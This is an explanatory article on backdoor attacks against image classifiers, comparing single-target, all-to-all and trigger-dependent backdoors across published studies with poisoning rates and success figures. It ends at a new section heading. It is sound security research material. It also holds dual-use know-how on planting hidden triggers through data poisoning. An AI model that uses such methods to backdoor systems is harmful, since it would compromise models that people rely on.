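# Single-target and multi-target backdoors in classifiers: how they differ and why most defences assume one target

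## What is a backdoor in a classifier, and how can it have several targets?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. The model works as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but when an input carries a particular mark, called the trigger, the model gives an answer that the attacker chose beforehand. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the first demonstrations on neural networks to 2017. Most of the research since then concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes.

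In the simplest kind of backdoor, the trigger always makes the classifier output the same class. Other backdoors have several target classes, and the output depends either on the picture's true class or on which of several triggers the attacker used. Most defences developed from work on the simplest kind, and a defence that works against one kind of multi-target backdoor may fail against the other.

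### What a classifier computes

A classifier assigns each input to one of K classes. A neural network does this by computing a score for each class, usually a probability, and choosing the class with the highest score. Given a photograph of a stop sign, a road-sign classifier might compute 0.97 for "stop", 0.02 for "speed limit" and 0.01 for "warning", so it would answer "stop".

Between the picture and the scores lie several layers of computation. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies them by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function:

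a_i = φ(w_i · a_(i−1) + b_i)

Here a_i is the list of numbers, or activations, that layer i produces, and w_i and b_i are that layer's weights and constants. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger shapes. The activations of the late layers are the model's internal features, a compressed description of the input that the last layer uses to compute the scores. Inputs with similar features get similar scores, so many defenders look for backdoors in these features.

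Training adjusts the model's weights using a training set, in which each input has a label that names its class. The training algorithm changes the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the model's scores are from the labels, added up over the whole set. It does not check whether the labels are correct. The owner then measures accuracy on a separate validation set, which tests the model only on the kinds of input that set contains.

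### The BadNets attack

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) exploited both of these gaps. They considered a user who lacks the computing power to train a network and so hires an outside company, or who downloads a ready-made model and adapts it. The user fixes the network's design and accepts the finished weights if they are accurate enough on a private validation set. A dishonest trainer therefore cannot add a separate trigger detector to the network, so the ordinary weights must both classify clean inputs and detect the trigger.

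Their first experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, and a network that normally reached 99.5 per cent accuracy. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of the image, and another was a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. This corner is always dark in the ordinary images. The researchers added triggered copies of randomly chosen training images, gave the copies false labels and trained the network on the enlarged set. In one series of runs, they labelled the copies of one digit i as another digit j, and tried all 90 combinations. The error on ordinary digits never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, and at least 99.91 per cent of the triggered digits received the false label. A user who validates the network only on images without triggers would therefore see no sign of the backdoor.

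The network has to detect the trigger to fit both the false and the correct labels, because only the trigger reliably separates the altered copies from unaltered images of the same digit. Gu and colleagues found evidence of this in the digit networks, where some filters in the first layer responded specifically to the trigger.

They then experimented with American traffic signs, using 8,612 images in three classes, which were stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. With each trigger, the altered network classified more than 90 per cent of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.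 The first-layer filters showed no obvious trigger detector this time, but three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when a trigger was present.

The damage also persisted after partial retraining. After a simulated user adapted one such network to Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9 per cent on ordinary images and 61.6 per cent on triggered ones.

A backdoor is a weakness that someone deliberately plants in a network, knowing in advance what will trigger it. Adversarial examples, which are easy to confuse with backdoors, are small changes to an input that cause errors by exploiting accidental weaknesses in an honestly trained network.

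### Terms and measures

In the stop-sign experiment, the sticker is the trigger. "Stop" is the source class, the true class of the image that carries the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target class, the class the attacker wants the classifier to assign to that image. A class pair is an ordered pair of source and target classes, here (stop, speed limit).

The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered. If D_p is the set of altered examples and D_b the set of untouched ones, the rate is

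α = |D_p| / (|D_p| + |D_b|)

A poisoning rate of 10 per cent was enough in the digit experiments, but the rate can be far lower. Guo and colleagues describe a face-recognition attack, also from 2017, that used a pair of black-framed glasses as the trigger and worked more than 90 per cent of the time at a poisoning rate of about one in ten thousand. In both attacks, the attacker gave the poisoned images false labels. In clean-label attacks, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays true.

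Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The attacker wants it to match the accuracy of a model without a backdoor, since the user would reject the model if accuracy visibly dropped. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the class the attacker intended. For a backdoor with one target t, Guo and colleagues compute it on triggered images from every class except t, because a model can classify an image of t as t without any backdoor.

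When a backdoor has several targets, a triggered image must be classified as the particular target intended for it. If a triggered stop sign is classified as one of the other targets, the attack counts as a failure. A model can therefore detect the trigger every time and misclassify every triggered image, yet still have a modest success rate because it often picks the wrong target. The user still gets a wrong answer in those cases.

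### Where a defender can act

Defenders can intervene at the training data, the finished model or the incoming inputs, depending on who trained the model. Guo and colleagues distinguish an attacker who runs the whole training process from one who only contributes data. When the attacker runs the training, the user receives a finished model and never sees the real training set. An honest trainer who receives poisoned data can instead search it for altered examples, remove them and train on the rest.

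Defences applied to a finished model can detect a backdoor or remove it. A detector judges whether the model as a whole is backdoored, and a user can refuse to deploy a model that it flags. Removal changes the weights, for example by deleting suspicious neurons or retraining on clean data, and it has to bring the attack success rate close to zero without greatly reducing clean accuracy. Some of these methods need access to the model's weights and activations, while others need only its outputs.

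Checks on incoming inputs run while the model is in use. The system can reject an input that seems to carry a trigger, or process every input in a way that would destroy any trigger. Speed matters, as Guo and colleagues note with the example of a self-driving car, and heavy processing lowers accuracy on inputs without a trigger.

### One trigger, several targets

Gu and colleagues planted a second type of backdoor in their digit network, meant to make it classify a triggered 0 as 1, a triggered 1 as 2, and so on through the digits. This is called an all-to-all backdoor because every class is both a source and a target. They used the same pixel or pattern as the trigger and changed only the false labels. The attack again worked on more than 99 per cent of triggered images.

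With a single-target backdoor, also known as all-to-one, the network can ignore the digit once it has detected the trigger. With an all-to-all backdoor, it must detect the trigger and still recognise the digit, because its output depends on both.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, write this dependence as a function G from source classes to target classes. The attacker wants the classifier to label a triggered image of class y as G(y). If G has the same value for every class, the backdoor is all-to-one. If G has X different values, the source classes fall into X groups, each with its own target. With K classes numbered from 0 to K−1, the usual all-to-all rule is G(y) = (y + 1) mod K, which maps each class to the next and the last class to the first. Under this definition, every backdoor with one trigger and more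 than one target is class-dependent.

A more general definition comes from Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, who built a detector for what they call X2X backdoors, the X standing for "any number". Let f be the classifier and δ the function that adds the trigger to an input. An X2X backdoor consists of δ and a set A of class pairs (s, t) that meets two conditions:

1. In every pair, the source s differs from the target t.
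2. No two pairs in A have the same source.

The attack succeeds perfectly if, for every pair (s, t) in A, f(δ(x)) = t for every input x of class s, while f still classifies inputs without the trigger correctly. A class that is not the source in any pair is not under attack.

The familiar mappings are special cases. In an all-to-one backdoor, A holds K−1 pairs, one from each other class to the same target. A one-to-one backdoor has a single pair, such as (stop, speed limit). An X-to-one backdoor falls between these two and sends some classes, but not all, to one target. An all-to-all backdoor has K pairs.

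Condition 2 follows from the fact that a classifier gives one answer per input. Suppose A contained both (stop, speed limit) and (stop, warning). Adding the trigger to a photograph of a stop sign produces one image, and the classifier assigns that image to one class. If the answer is "speed limit", the attack has failed for the second pair, and if the answer is "warning", it has failed for the first. Xiang and colleagues measure failure with the 0–1 loss, which is 0 when the answer is the intended class and 1 otherwise. For any triggered stop sign x,

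loss(speed limit, f(δ(x))) + loss(warning, f(δ(x))) ≥ 1

Averaged over all stop signs, the success rates of the two pairs can therefore add up to at most 100 per cent, so they cannot both be high. They could be 50 and 50, for example, or 90 and 10.

An attacker can accept this limit and give up control over the exact outcome. *A multitarget backdooring attack on deep neural networks* describes one trigger with a set of targets, where the individual image determines which target the model outputs. Two stop signs with the same trigger may therefore be classified differently. This attack falls outside the X2X family because the true class no longer determines the target.

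Condition 2 still allows many backdoors. An attacker can redirect each class to any of the K−1 others or leave it alone, which gives K choices per class. Excluding the case where every class is left alone, there are K^K − 1 possible backdoors. For ten classes that is just under ten billion, of which ten are all-to-one.

### A four-class example

The table shows three backdoors in a road-sign classifier with four classes: stop, speed limit, warning and yield. It lists the model's output for every triggered input, assuming that each backdoor works perfectly. The first backdoor always produces "speed limit". The second is all-to-all and causes inputs from each class to be classified as the next class. The third is trigger-dependent and has four triggers, A to D, each with its own target.

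| True class | Single-target | All-to-all | Trigger A | Trigger B | Trigger C | Trigger D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | speed limit | speed limit | stop | speed limit | warning | yield |
| speed limit | speed limit | warning | stop | speed limit | warning | yield |
| warning | speed limit | yield | stop | speed limit | warning | yield |
| yield | speed limit | stop | stop | speed limit | warning | yield |

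Without a trigger, all three models return the true class.

The column for trigger B is identical to the single-target column. A trigger-dependent backdoor is in effect several single-target backdoors in one model, and both Xiang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues describe such attacks this way. The all-to-all column matches none of the others, because its trigger sends each class to a different target class.

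A trigger-dependent backdoor has several trigger functions δ_1, δ_2, ..., each with a fixed target t_k, so that f(δ_k(x)) = t_k whatever the class of x. A class-dependent backdoor has one trigger function δ, and f(δ(x)) = G(y), where y is the class of x. Someone who knows the trigger can predict the classifier's output for a trigger-dependent backdoor without looking at the picture, but for a class-dependent backdoor they also need to know what the picture shows.

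The backdoors also differ in how many pairs of source and target classes they cover. With four classes, the single-target backdoor covers three pairs, the all-to-all backdoor covers four, and the trigger-dependent backdoor covers all twelve. The trigger-dependent backdoor still follows the rule of one target per source, because that rule applies to each trigger separately.

In the table, a stop sign with the trigger is classified as "speed limit" under the single-target backdoor, the all-to-all backdoor and trigger B. A defender who has only that image cannot tell which of the three models misclassified it. Putting the same trigger on a warning sign would reveal whether the backdoor is all-to-all, but the defender would need a second trigger to distinguish the other two.

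The two arrangements also suit different attackers. With a class-dependent backdoor, an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer has to start from an image of the class that maps to it. In the example, the model labels only a triggered yield sign as "stop". With a trigger-dependent backdoor, the attacker can use any image and choose the outcome at the time of the attack, but the model has to distinguish between several triggers.

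### How trigger-dependent backdoors developed

In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) made every class in a dataset available as a target. Their two simpler methods encoded the target in the trigger's position. Each class had its own region of the image, which no other class could share, and a trigger placed there made the classifier predict that class, whatever the trigger looked like.

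Their third method removed this restriction with a conditional trigger generator, a small neural network that takes random numbers and a target class and produces a trigger for that class. The pattern itself indicates the target, so it can appear in any of the permitted places. Because the random numbers vary, each class has many triggers. In the main version of the attack, the attacker trains the generator together with the classifier and so needs control of the training process.

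One-to-N, which Mingfu Xue and colleagues also published in 2020, tied several targets to one simple mark by changing its strength. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (Hou, Hua and colleagues, 2022) describes the mark as a small square in the bottom right corner of the image, with different levels of pixel change for different targets. The "one" in the name refers to the shape of the mark. Each level changes the input differently and so is a different δ_k, which is why a single stop sign can have several targets. The attacker needs to alter only the training data, but *SFIBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the method can target only a few classes.

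A later attack from the same group hides a mark in the red, green or blue channel, and the channel used determines which of three targets the classifier outputs (Xue, Ni and colleagues, 2022, *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*). The marks are invisible to the eye, but the attack is limited to three targets because there are only three channels.

The M-to-N attack of Hou and colleagues has N targets, each with M triggers, any one of which is enough to produce that target. The triggers are ordinary training images of the target class, blended invisibly into other pictures. Their example is a company where face recognition opens the managers' office doors. An intruder who wants to enter several offices has to pass as several people, and if a defender neutralises one trigger, the others for the same door still work. Hou and colleagues call theirs the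 first attack with both several targets and several triggers, but the generator of Salem and colleagues had earlier produced more than one trigger for each target.

The more recent *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) can target any class, but the attacker must control training. Yin and colleagues' attack can also target every class, and it requires altering only the training data. Their motivating example is an attacker who fools a face-recognition model to get into a company's backend systems. If the attacker has a trigger for passing as an employee named Bob, and Bob leaves the company, the attacker can switch to the trigger for Alice without planting a new backdoor. *One-to-N Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Spherical Trigger* (Shan, Lian and Wang, 2025) applies the One-to-N idea to three-dimensional scans by adding a sphere whose properties encode the target.

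### Several triggers, random labels and other look-alikes

The number of triggers in a backdoor does not determine the number of targets. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) planted ten different triggers in the same model under several labelling rules. Under the first rule, all ten triggers led to one class, so the backdoor had a single target. Under the second, every trigger made the model label inputs from each class as the next class, so the backdoor had several targets. This second backdoor is class-dependent because the target depends on the input's original class and stays the same whichever trigger is used.

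Several triggers can also work as parts of one. In N-to-One, a second attack built by Xue and colleagues, the model gives the single target class only when hidden marks are present in all three colour channels. A defender can largely disable N-to-One by destroying any one of these marks, but must destroy every trigger for a target to stop M-to-N from reaching it.

In their traffic-sign experiments, Gu and colleagues also gave triggered images a wrong label chosen at random. The resulting network classified only 1.3 per cent of triggered images correctly, and its predictions for them were spread over several classes. Hou and colleagues class such attacks as untargeted, although they may look like backdoors with several targets, because the attacker does not choose the classes and cannot predict the output for a given image. They add that dataset owners can use the technique to protect their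 copyright.

The third rule of Li and colleagues, All2Random, replaces the label of an altered image with one drawn at random from all the classes. If each image had its own draw, no model could learn to predict the result, and with ten classes the success rate would stay near 10 per cent. Li and colleagues report an average of 86.4 per cent at their highest poisoning rate. The most likely explanation is that each trigger kept one randomly chosen class, which would make All2Random an ordinary trigger-dependent backdoor, though a looser way of counting success could also produce such a figure.

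### Conflicting names

Researchers do not agree on what "multi-target" means. Hou and colleagues count all-to-all attacks as single-target backdoors because any given image can reach only one class. Under the usual rule, for example, a triggered 3 can only become a 4. Yin and colleagues likewise reserve "multi-target" for attacks in which each target has its own trigger, but Wang and colleagues apply it to attacks with one trigger and several targets. In *Multi-Targeted Backdoor*, Kwon, Yoon and Park (2020) use it for one trigger that leads several models to different classes.

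Papers use different terms for attacks with one target. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on digits with one source class and one target class as a "single target attack", which Xiang and colleagues would call a one-to-one backdoor. Xue and colleagues use "One-to-One" more broadly, for any attack with one trigger and one target, including attacks that draw on every source class.

Hou and colleagues count the classes that a backdoor can make the model assign to one image, which is what an attacker with a particular face or road sign cares about. One can also count the target classes in the whole model, which gives ten for an all-to-all backdoor in a ten-class model. The second count suits a defender better. In the setting that Xiang and colleagues assume, the defender has the trained model and a small set of clean images but no triggered ones, and has to find out which classes are involved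 without knowing which class the attacker wants for any image.

The term "multi-target" can refer to both One-to-N and all-to-all backdoors, which affects how to read test results. Wang and colleagues note that some defences designed for all-to-one backdoors can also mitigate One-to-N. A defence may therefore have good results against "multi-target" attacks even though nobody has tested it on an all-to-all model.

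## How do models with several targets behave differently?

An all-to-all model has to recognise both the picture and the trigger, while single-target and One-to-N models need to recognise only the trigger. The extra step makes all-to-all backdoors harder to plant, but it also removes some of the signs defenders use to detect them.

### Why a single target is easy to learn

A network trained on poisoned data learns both to classify ordinary images and to assign triggered images to the attacker's classes. With a single target, the backdoor task is much simpler than the ordinary one, because the network only has to detect a fixed pattern and raise the score of one class. *BadPatches* (2025), a study of attacks on vision models built from several specialised sub-networks, calls the result a shortcut.

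*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses mathematically how the shortcut forms in a very simplified network. Let π be the poisoning rate and A the distance by which the trigger shifts an input. If the network can only reweight fixed features, the trigger's contribution to the margin (the lead of one class over another) is proportional to πA². If the network can adapt its features during training, the poisoned examples create a dedicated trigger detector, and the contribution is proportional to πA⁴. Doubling A then multiplies the contribution by 16 instead of 4. A distinctive trigger can therefore make up for a low poisoning rate, which is consistent with the success of attacks that alter well under one per cent of the training data.

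### Why a class-dependent backdoor needs the true class

A trigger detector of this kind cannot produce an all-to-all backdoor by itself. Suppose the trigger adds a fixed amount v_i to the score of each class i, whatever the picture shows. For a single-target backdoor, it is enough to make the amount for the target class very large. Now take three classes and the all-to-all rule that sends 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0. Without the trigger, a picture of class 0 scores higher for class 0 than for class 1, and the trigger has to overturn that lead by adding more to class 1 than to class 0. The same goes for the other two pairs, so the attacker needs

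v_1 − v_0 > 0, v_2 − v_1 > 0 and v_0 − v_2 > 0

The three differences add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. The same argument works for a cycle of any length. In an all-to-all model, the trigger must therefore change the scores of a cat image and a truck image differently, so the network has to combine the trigger with information about the class.

Wang and colleagues describe a two-step process in which the network recognises which group of source classes an image belongs to, then outputs the target assigned to that group. The recognition step closely resembles ordinary classification, so the backdoor task is about as hard as the normal one. Wang and colleagues also say that the two tasks use much the same neurons, which makes it difficult to delete the backdoor without damaging the classifier.

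*Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) points out that an attacker's all-to-all mapping over K classes breaks down into K attacks that use the same trigger, each with its own class pair. But the network cannot handle them as separate shortcuts, because the trigger is identical in all of them and only the rest of the image shows which pair applies.

The need to recognise the picture also limits the attack's success rate. If the network mistakes a triggered cat for a dog, it will probably output the target meant for dogs. The success rate of an all-to-all backdoor should therefore not be much higher than the model's ordinary accuracy. A single-target backdoor has no such limit. With a few targets the limit is looser, because confusing two source classes doesn't change the output when both have the same target.

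### Success rates with one to ten targets

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of the number of targets, X, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. They trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on data poisoned with one trigger, a white square three pixels wide. They kept the trigger the same and varied X from 1 to 10. With ten targets they used the usual next-class rule, and with fewer they assigned the source classes to targets at random. They ran each setting five times.

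At a poisoning rate of 0.2 per cent, the attack succeeded 87.8 per cent of the time with one target, 50.7 per cent with five and 43.8 per cent with ten. A network that detected the trigger but picked one of ten targets at random would succeed 10 per cent of the time, so even the ten-target model had learned much of the mapping.

The drop probably comes partly from having fewer poisoned examples per class pair, as well as from the harder task. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a rate of 0.2 per cent means about 100 poisoned ones. The network learns a single-target rule from all 100, but with ten targets it has only about ten examples for each class pair. The experiment cannot separate the two effects because it fixed the total number of poisoned images.

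More poisoning narrows the gap considerably. At 0.5 per cent poisoning, the success rate was 81.7 per cent with two targets, 74.8 per cent with six and 75.9 per cent with ten, and the differences beyond six targets were smaller than the variation between runs. At 5 per cent poisoning, it was 97.4 per cent with one target, 89.2 per cent with two and 87.6 per cent with five. The single-target backdoor's success rate was therefore higher than the network's 91.7 per cent accuracy on clean images, and the multi-target rates were slightly lower.

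The success rate also depends on which source class goes to which target, and better mappings raised it by up to 28 percentage points.

Backdoors with several targets hardly change accuracy on clean inputs. Wang and colleagues tested their improved mappings with two, five and ten targets, and the average difference in clean accuracy from a clean model was at most 0.4 percentage points. In the digit experiments of Gu and colleagues, the all-to-all network's error rate on clean images was 0.03 percentage points lower than the original network's.

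Other researchers have also found lower success with all-to-all backdoors. *WaNet* (2021), whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, reports a small drop compared with the single-target version and a lowest success rate of 78.58 per cent. It attributes the drop to the target varying from input to input. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) tested the next-class rule on CIFAR-10 with a similar network and a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, and found success rates well below those for a single target. Gu and colleagues got more than 99 per cent with all-to-all backdoors, but on handwritten digits, which their network recognised almost perfectly anyway.

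### What changes inside the model

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report two measurements that show the difference more directly. They first tracked the loss on clean and poisoned examples separately during the early epochs, or passes through the training set. With one target, the loss on poisoned examples fell rapidly, as one would expect if the network learns the shortcut before it learns to tell cats from dogs. This early advantage shrank as the number of targets grew, and with ten targets the loss was higher on poisoned examples than on clean ones.

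A single poisoned image helps explain the reversal. Under the next-class rule, a cat image with the trigger is labelled "deer". A network that has begun to recognise cats but has not yet learned what the trigger means will output "cat", so progress on the ordinary task at first raises the loss on the poisoned image. The network can correct this only by learning both to recognise the class and to output the next one when the trigger is present.

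The other measurement concerns batch normalisation, a step that many image networks apply between layers to keep activations in a convenient range. For an activation x, it computes

y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation, and γ and β are numbers that the network learns. Wang and colleagues increased the learned parameters in more and more layers of the finished models and watched whether the predictions changed. On clean images, accuracy fell quickly. On triggered images in the single-target model, the output stayed at the target class. In all the models with more than one target, accuracy on triggered images fell quickly too.

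Wang and colleagues attribute the single-target model's stability to overfitting to the trigger. The target's score may be so far above the others that distorting the activations does not close the gap. In a class-dependent model, the backdoor prediction depends partly on the same fine distinctions as ordinary classification, so the distortion disrupts both the backdoor and normal predictions.

They expect One-to-N models to keep the overfitting because each trigger still has a fixed target. They did not publish the same curves for One-to-N, but a defence that relies on triggered predictions being stable worked much better against it than against most of their one-trigger backdoors. The size of the smallest image change that leads to each class is another sign of a backdoor that stands out with one target but not with several.

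These results cover one small network and one dataset, and the measurements come from researchers who invented an improved attack and so had a reason to show that existing defences fail. Still, both are consistent with the simple argument about scores, and it would be surprising if larger networks could learn an all-to-all backdoor without recognising the pictures.

### Ten triggers in one model

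The ten-trigger models of Li and colleagues allow a comparison between the two kinds of multi-target backdoor. The triggers included a single changed pixel, a checkerboard patch, a colour filter and a slight warping, and each was applied to a separate set of images. The researchers trained four networks on CIFAR-10: two convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and two vision transformers, a newer design that splits the image into patches and relates them to one another. The transformers had already been trained on other images.

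The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over the ten triggers and four networks. The poisoning rate is the total for all ten triggers.

| Poisoning rate | All triggers lead to one class | All triggers lead to the next class | Random targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.5 | 88.0 | 86.4 |
| 1% | 82.9 | 38.4 | 65.7 |
| 0.5% | 64.0 | 15.4 | 41.2 |
| 0.2% | 33.3 | 3.0 | 23.3 |

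The last column shows the All2Random rule, which most likely gave each trigger one randomly chosen target rather than a new one for every image. The results for individual triggers support this. At the highest poisoning rate, seven of the ten triggers succeeded between 90 and 100 per cent of the time, and an eighth succeeded 88.7 per cent of the time. The other two were the checkerboard patch, at 51.6 per cent, and a slightly altered version of it, at 41.8 per cent.

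Those two figures add up to 93.4 per cent, and the sum lies between 90 and 96 per cent in each of the four networks. If a network cannot distinguish the two patches, they act as one trigger with two targets, and their success rates cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. When both patches led to the same class, each succeeded almost every time. We would expect these results from fixed targets, and they are hard to explain if every image had its own random label.

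Without the two look-alike patches, this trigger-dependent backdoor has an average success rate of 96.3 per cent at 10 per cent poisoning, close to the 98.5 per cent for a single target. Using several targets lowers the success rate only slightly as long as the network can distinguish the triggers.

Using ten triggers does not by itself reduce the attack's success rate much. With a single target, ResNet-18 and a total poisoning rate of 10 per cent, the average success rate was 97.95 per cent when all ten triggers were in one model and 97.96 per cent when they were in separate models. However, the triggers do interfere with each other when the attacker plants them one after another. The single-pixel trigger's success rate fell from 91.85 per cent to 40.95 per cent after training on the checkerboard patch, and to 2.48 per cent after training on a third trigger.

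The figures in the all-to-all column fall fastest as the poisoning rate goes down. Li and colleagues suspect that the next-class rule causes conflicts between triggers and labels. The small number of poisoned images per trigger may explain much of the fall. At a total rate of 0.2 per cent, each trigger appears in about ten training images, or roughly one for each class pair. When Wang and colleagues used a single trigger in all the poisoned images at that rate, it still succeeded 43.8 per cent of the time.

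The same experiments can test whether ordinary accuracy limits an all-to-all backdoor. The next table shows results, as percentages, for the checkerboard patch at a total poisoning rate of 10 per cent. The lower two rows are for larger photographs in 20 classes from ImageNet.

| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy of the all-to-all model | All-to-all success | Single-target success |
|---|---|---|---|
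| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 90.7 | 86.0 | 100 |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 100 |
| ViT-Small, CIFAR-10 | 98.3 | 98.2 | 100 |
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-10 | 98.5 | 98.0 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet subset | 75.5 | 47.8 | 90.2 |
| ViT-Base, ImageNet subset | 93.7 | 91.6 | 97.9 |

The success rate of an all-to-all backdoor rises with the model's clean accuracy and never exceeds it. This is true of all ten triggers in all four CIFAR-10 networks, although the weaker triggers often fall well below that limit. With a single target, all ten triggers succeeded more often than the model classified clean images correctly in the two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The contrast is clearest for ResNet-50, which misclassified about a quarter of clean ImageNet images but assigned 90.2 per cent of triggered ones to the single target.

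An all-to-all backdoor therefore works better in a more accurate classifier. The low success rates that once made these attacks seem unimportant came largely from small networks and low poisoning rates, so they don't reliably indicate how well the attacks would work on a more accurate model.

Li and colleagues also plotted ResNet-18's internal features for triggered images, with a different colour for each trigger. They used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and keeps similar items close together as far as possible. The images formed distinct clusters with a single target or random targets, some small and compact and others larger, but no meaningful clusters with the next-class rule.

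This again fits the mechanism. If the trigger alone decides the output, images with the same trigger end up with similar features, but if the output depends on the class, those images need features that lead to ten different answers, and images with different triggers may need the same features. The t-SNE plots are weaker evidence than the success rates because distances in them can be misleading, but they suggest that a defender who looks for a tight group of suspicious features will find less evidence of a backdoor in an all-to-all model.

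### How many targets can a trigger-dependent backdoor have?

A class-dependent backdoor cannot have more targets than the model has classes, and it becomes harder to learn as the number of targets approaches that limit. For trigger-dependent backdoors, the main difficulty is making the triggers distinct. *FFCBA* (2025), a clean-label attack on every class of a dataset, lists two requirements that conflict when there are many targets. Triggers for the same target must closely resemble one another, and triggers for different targets must differ enough for the model to match each with its class.

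Miah, Icer and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem with only four targets in *NoiseAttack*. Their trigger is random noise over the whole image, and the strength of the noise determines the target. For example, faint noise might make the model classify an airplane as a bird, and stronger noise as a cat. The trigger works on only one source class, because the training data also contain noisy images of the other classes with their correct labels. The attack is therefore a set of one-to-one backdoors with separate triggers, and the network has to recognise both the source class and the noise level.

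On CIFAR-10, NoiseAttack succeeded 97.2 per cent of the time with one target, 93.2 with two, 91.5 with three and 77.2 with four. Miah and colleagues attribute the last drop to the noise levels being closer together, since more targets need more levels. The figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested with the noise levels that gave the highest success rates, and these often differed from the levels used in training.

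One-to-N attacks, which also rely on the strength of a mark, have the same weakness. When Yin and colleagues tried to extend One-to-N to every class of three datasets, its success rate was about 60 per cent on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but only about 15 per cent on a set of German traffic signs and 10 to 12 per cent on 100 classes from ImageNet. They were promoting a rival attack, which may have biased the comparison, but the pattern agrees with the results for NoiseAttack.

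Their own attack separates the triggers by position instead of strength, giving each target its own small region of the image and its own colour channel. On the same three datasets, the average success rate was above 99 per cent, and clean accuracy fell by at most about 1.5 percentage points. When they put two different patterns in the same region and channel, the success rates for those two targets were 90.8 and 89.2 per cent, so some interference returned once the triggers overlapped. The attack poisoned a fairly large share of the training data, 2.5 or 3 per cent, which on CIFAR-10 is about 150 images per target.

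An attacker targeting a thousand classes could not poison 150 images for each without being noticed. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) showed in *Universal Backdoor Attacks* that far fewer are enough. They targeted all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, a dataset of about 1.3 million photographs, by altering only the training data. Classes that an image network represents similarly get triggers that share elements, so an example poisoned for one class also helps the model learn the triggers for related classes.

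The table compares their visible patches with a baseline in which every class had its own random patch. It shows the average success rate over all 1,000 targets, in per cent.

| Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | Related patches | Random patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 80.1 | 0.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.39% | 95.5 | 2.1 |
| 8,000 | 0.62% | 95.7 | 100 |

The smallest attack used two poisoned images per class. Accuracy on clean images was the same as for a model trained on clean data. With enough poison, the random patches worked better than the related ones, some of which were too similar for the network to tell apart. With less poison, the random patches failed almost completely. The network learned the related patches gradually from the start. Schneider and colleagues found that it learned the random patches only after about 70 of its 90 epochs, when it had begun to memorise individual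 training images. Stopping training earlier would have prevented the random-patch backdoor.

The late learning shows that a backdoor with many triggers can behave differently from a set of single-target backdoors, even though each trigger has a fixed target. If there are a thousand triggers with a handful of examples each, the network may not learn any of them quickly. A defender therefore cannot assume that every trigger-dependent backdoor will show the rapid fall in loss that Wang and colleagues saw with one target.

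Schneider and colleagues then tested datasets with more classes, altering 12,000 images in each. The attack's success rate was 99.7 per cent with 2,000 classes, 91.8 per cent with 4,000 and 47.3 per cent with 6,000. With the random patches, the rate was almost perfect for 2,000 classes and nearly zero for the larger sets. In their summary, they describe controlling models with up to 6,000 classes, but at that size the attack failed more often than it worked.

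These triggers are visible, as black-and-white grids or coloured blocks. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, made invisible triggers for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their attack succeeded 72.0 per cent of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.16 per cent and 93.8 per cent at 0.62 per cent, and clean accuracy did not change. At the lower rate, a version of the earlier attack that blends its trigger over the whole image succeeded only 0.4 per cent of the time, while the visible patches of Schneider and colleagues reached 80.1 per cent. The invisible triggers worked less well on a vision transformer, succeeding 5.1 per cent of the time at the lower poisoning rate and 75.4 per cent at the higher.

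Lin and colleagues explain their results with a calculation that fits trigger-dependent backdoors in general. Let v_t be the average change in the model's late features when the attacker adds the trigger for target t, and let w_t and w_k be the weights that the last layer uses to score t and some other class k. The trigger then increases the lead of t over k by

Δ_(t,k) = (w_t − w_k) · v_t

If this increase is large enough for nearly every other class k, the model will classify images from all of those classes as t. Each target needs one such shift, which can be much the same for an image of a cat and an image of a truck. An all-to-all backdoor cannot work this way, because no single shift can move every class to its own target when the targets form a cycle. This is why, at the same low poisoning rate, an attacker can reach a thousand targets with a thousand triggers more reliably than ten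 targets with one trigger.

Because of the sharing between triggers, a defender who wants to protect one important class has to check the whole dataset, including images with other labels. In a further experiment, Schneider and colleagues poisoned a single image for each of 100 ImageNet classes and varied the amount of poison in the other 900 classes. As the poison elsewhere increased, the attack's success rate for the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to more than 70 per cent. Inspecting the images labelled with any one of those 100 classes would turn up at most one poisoned example.

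## Why do most defences assume one target?

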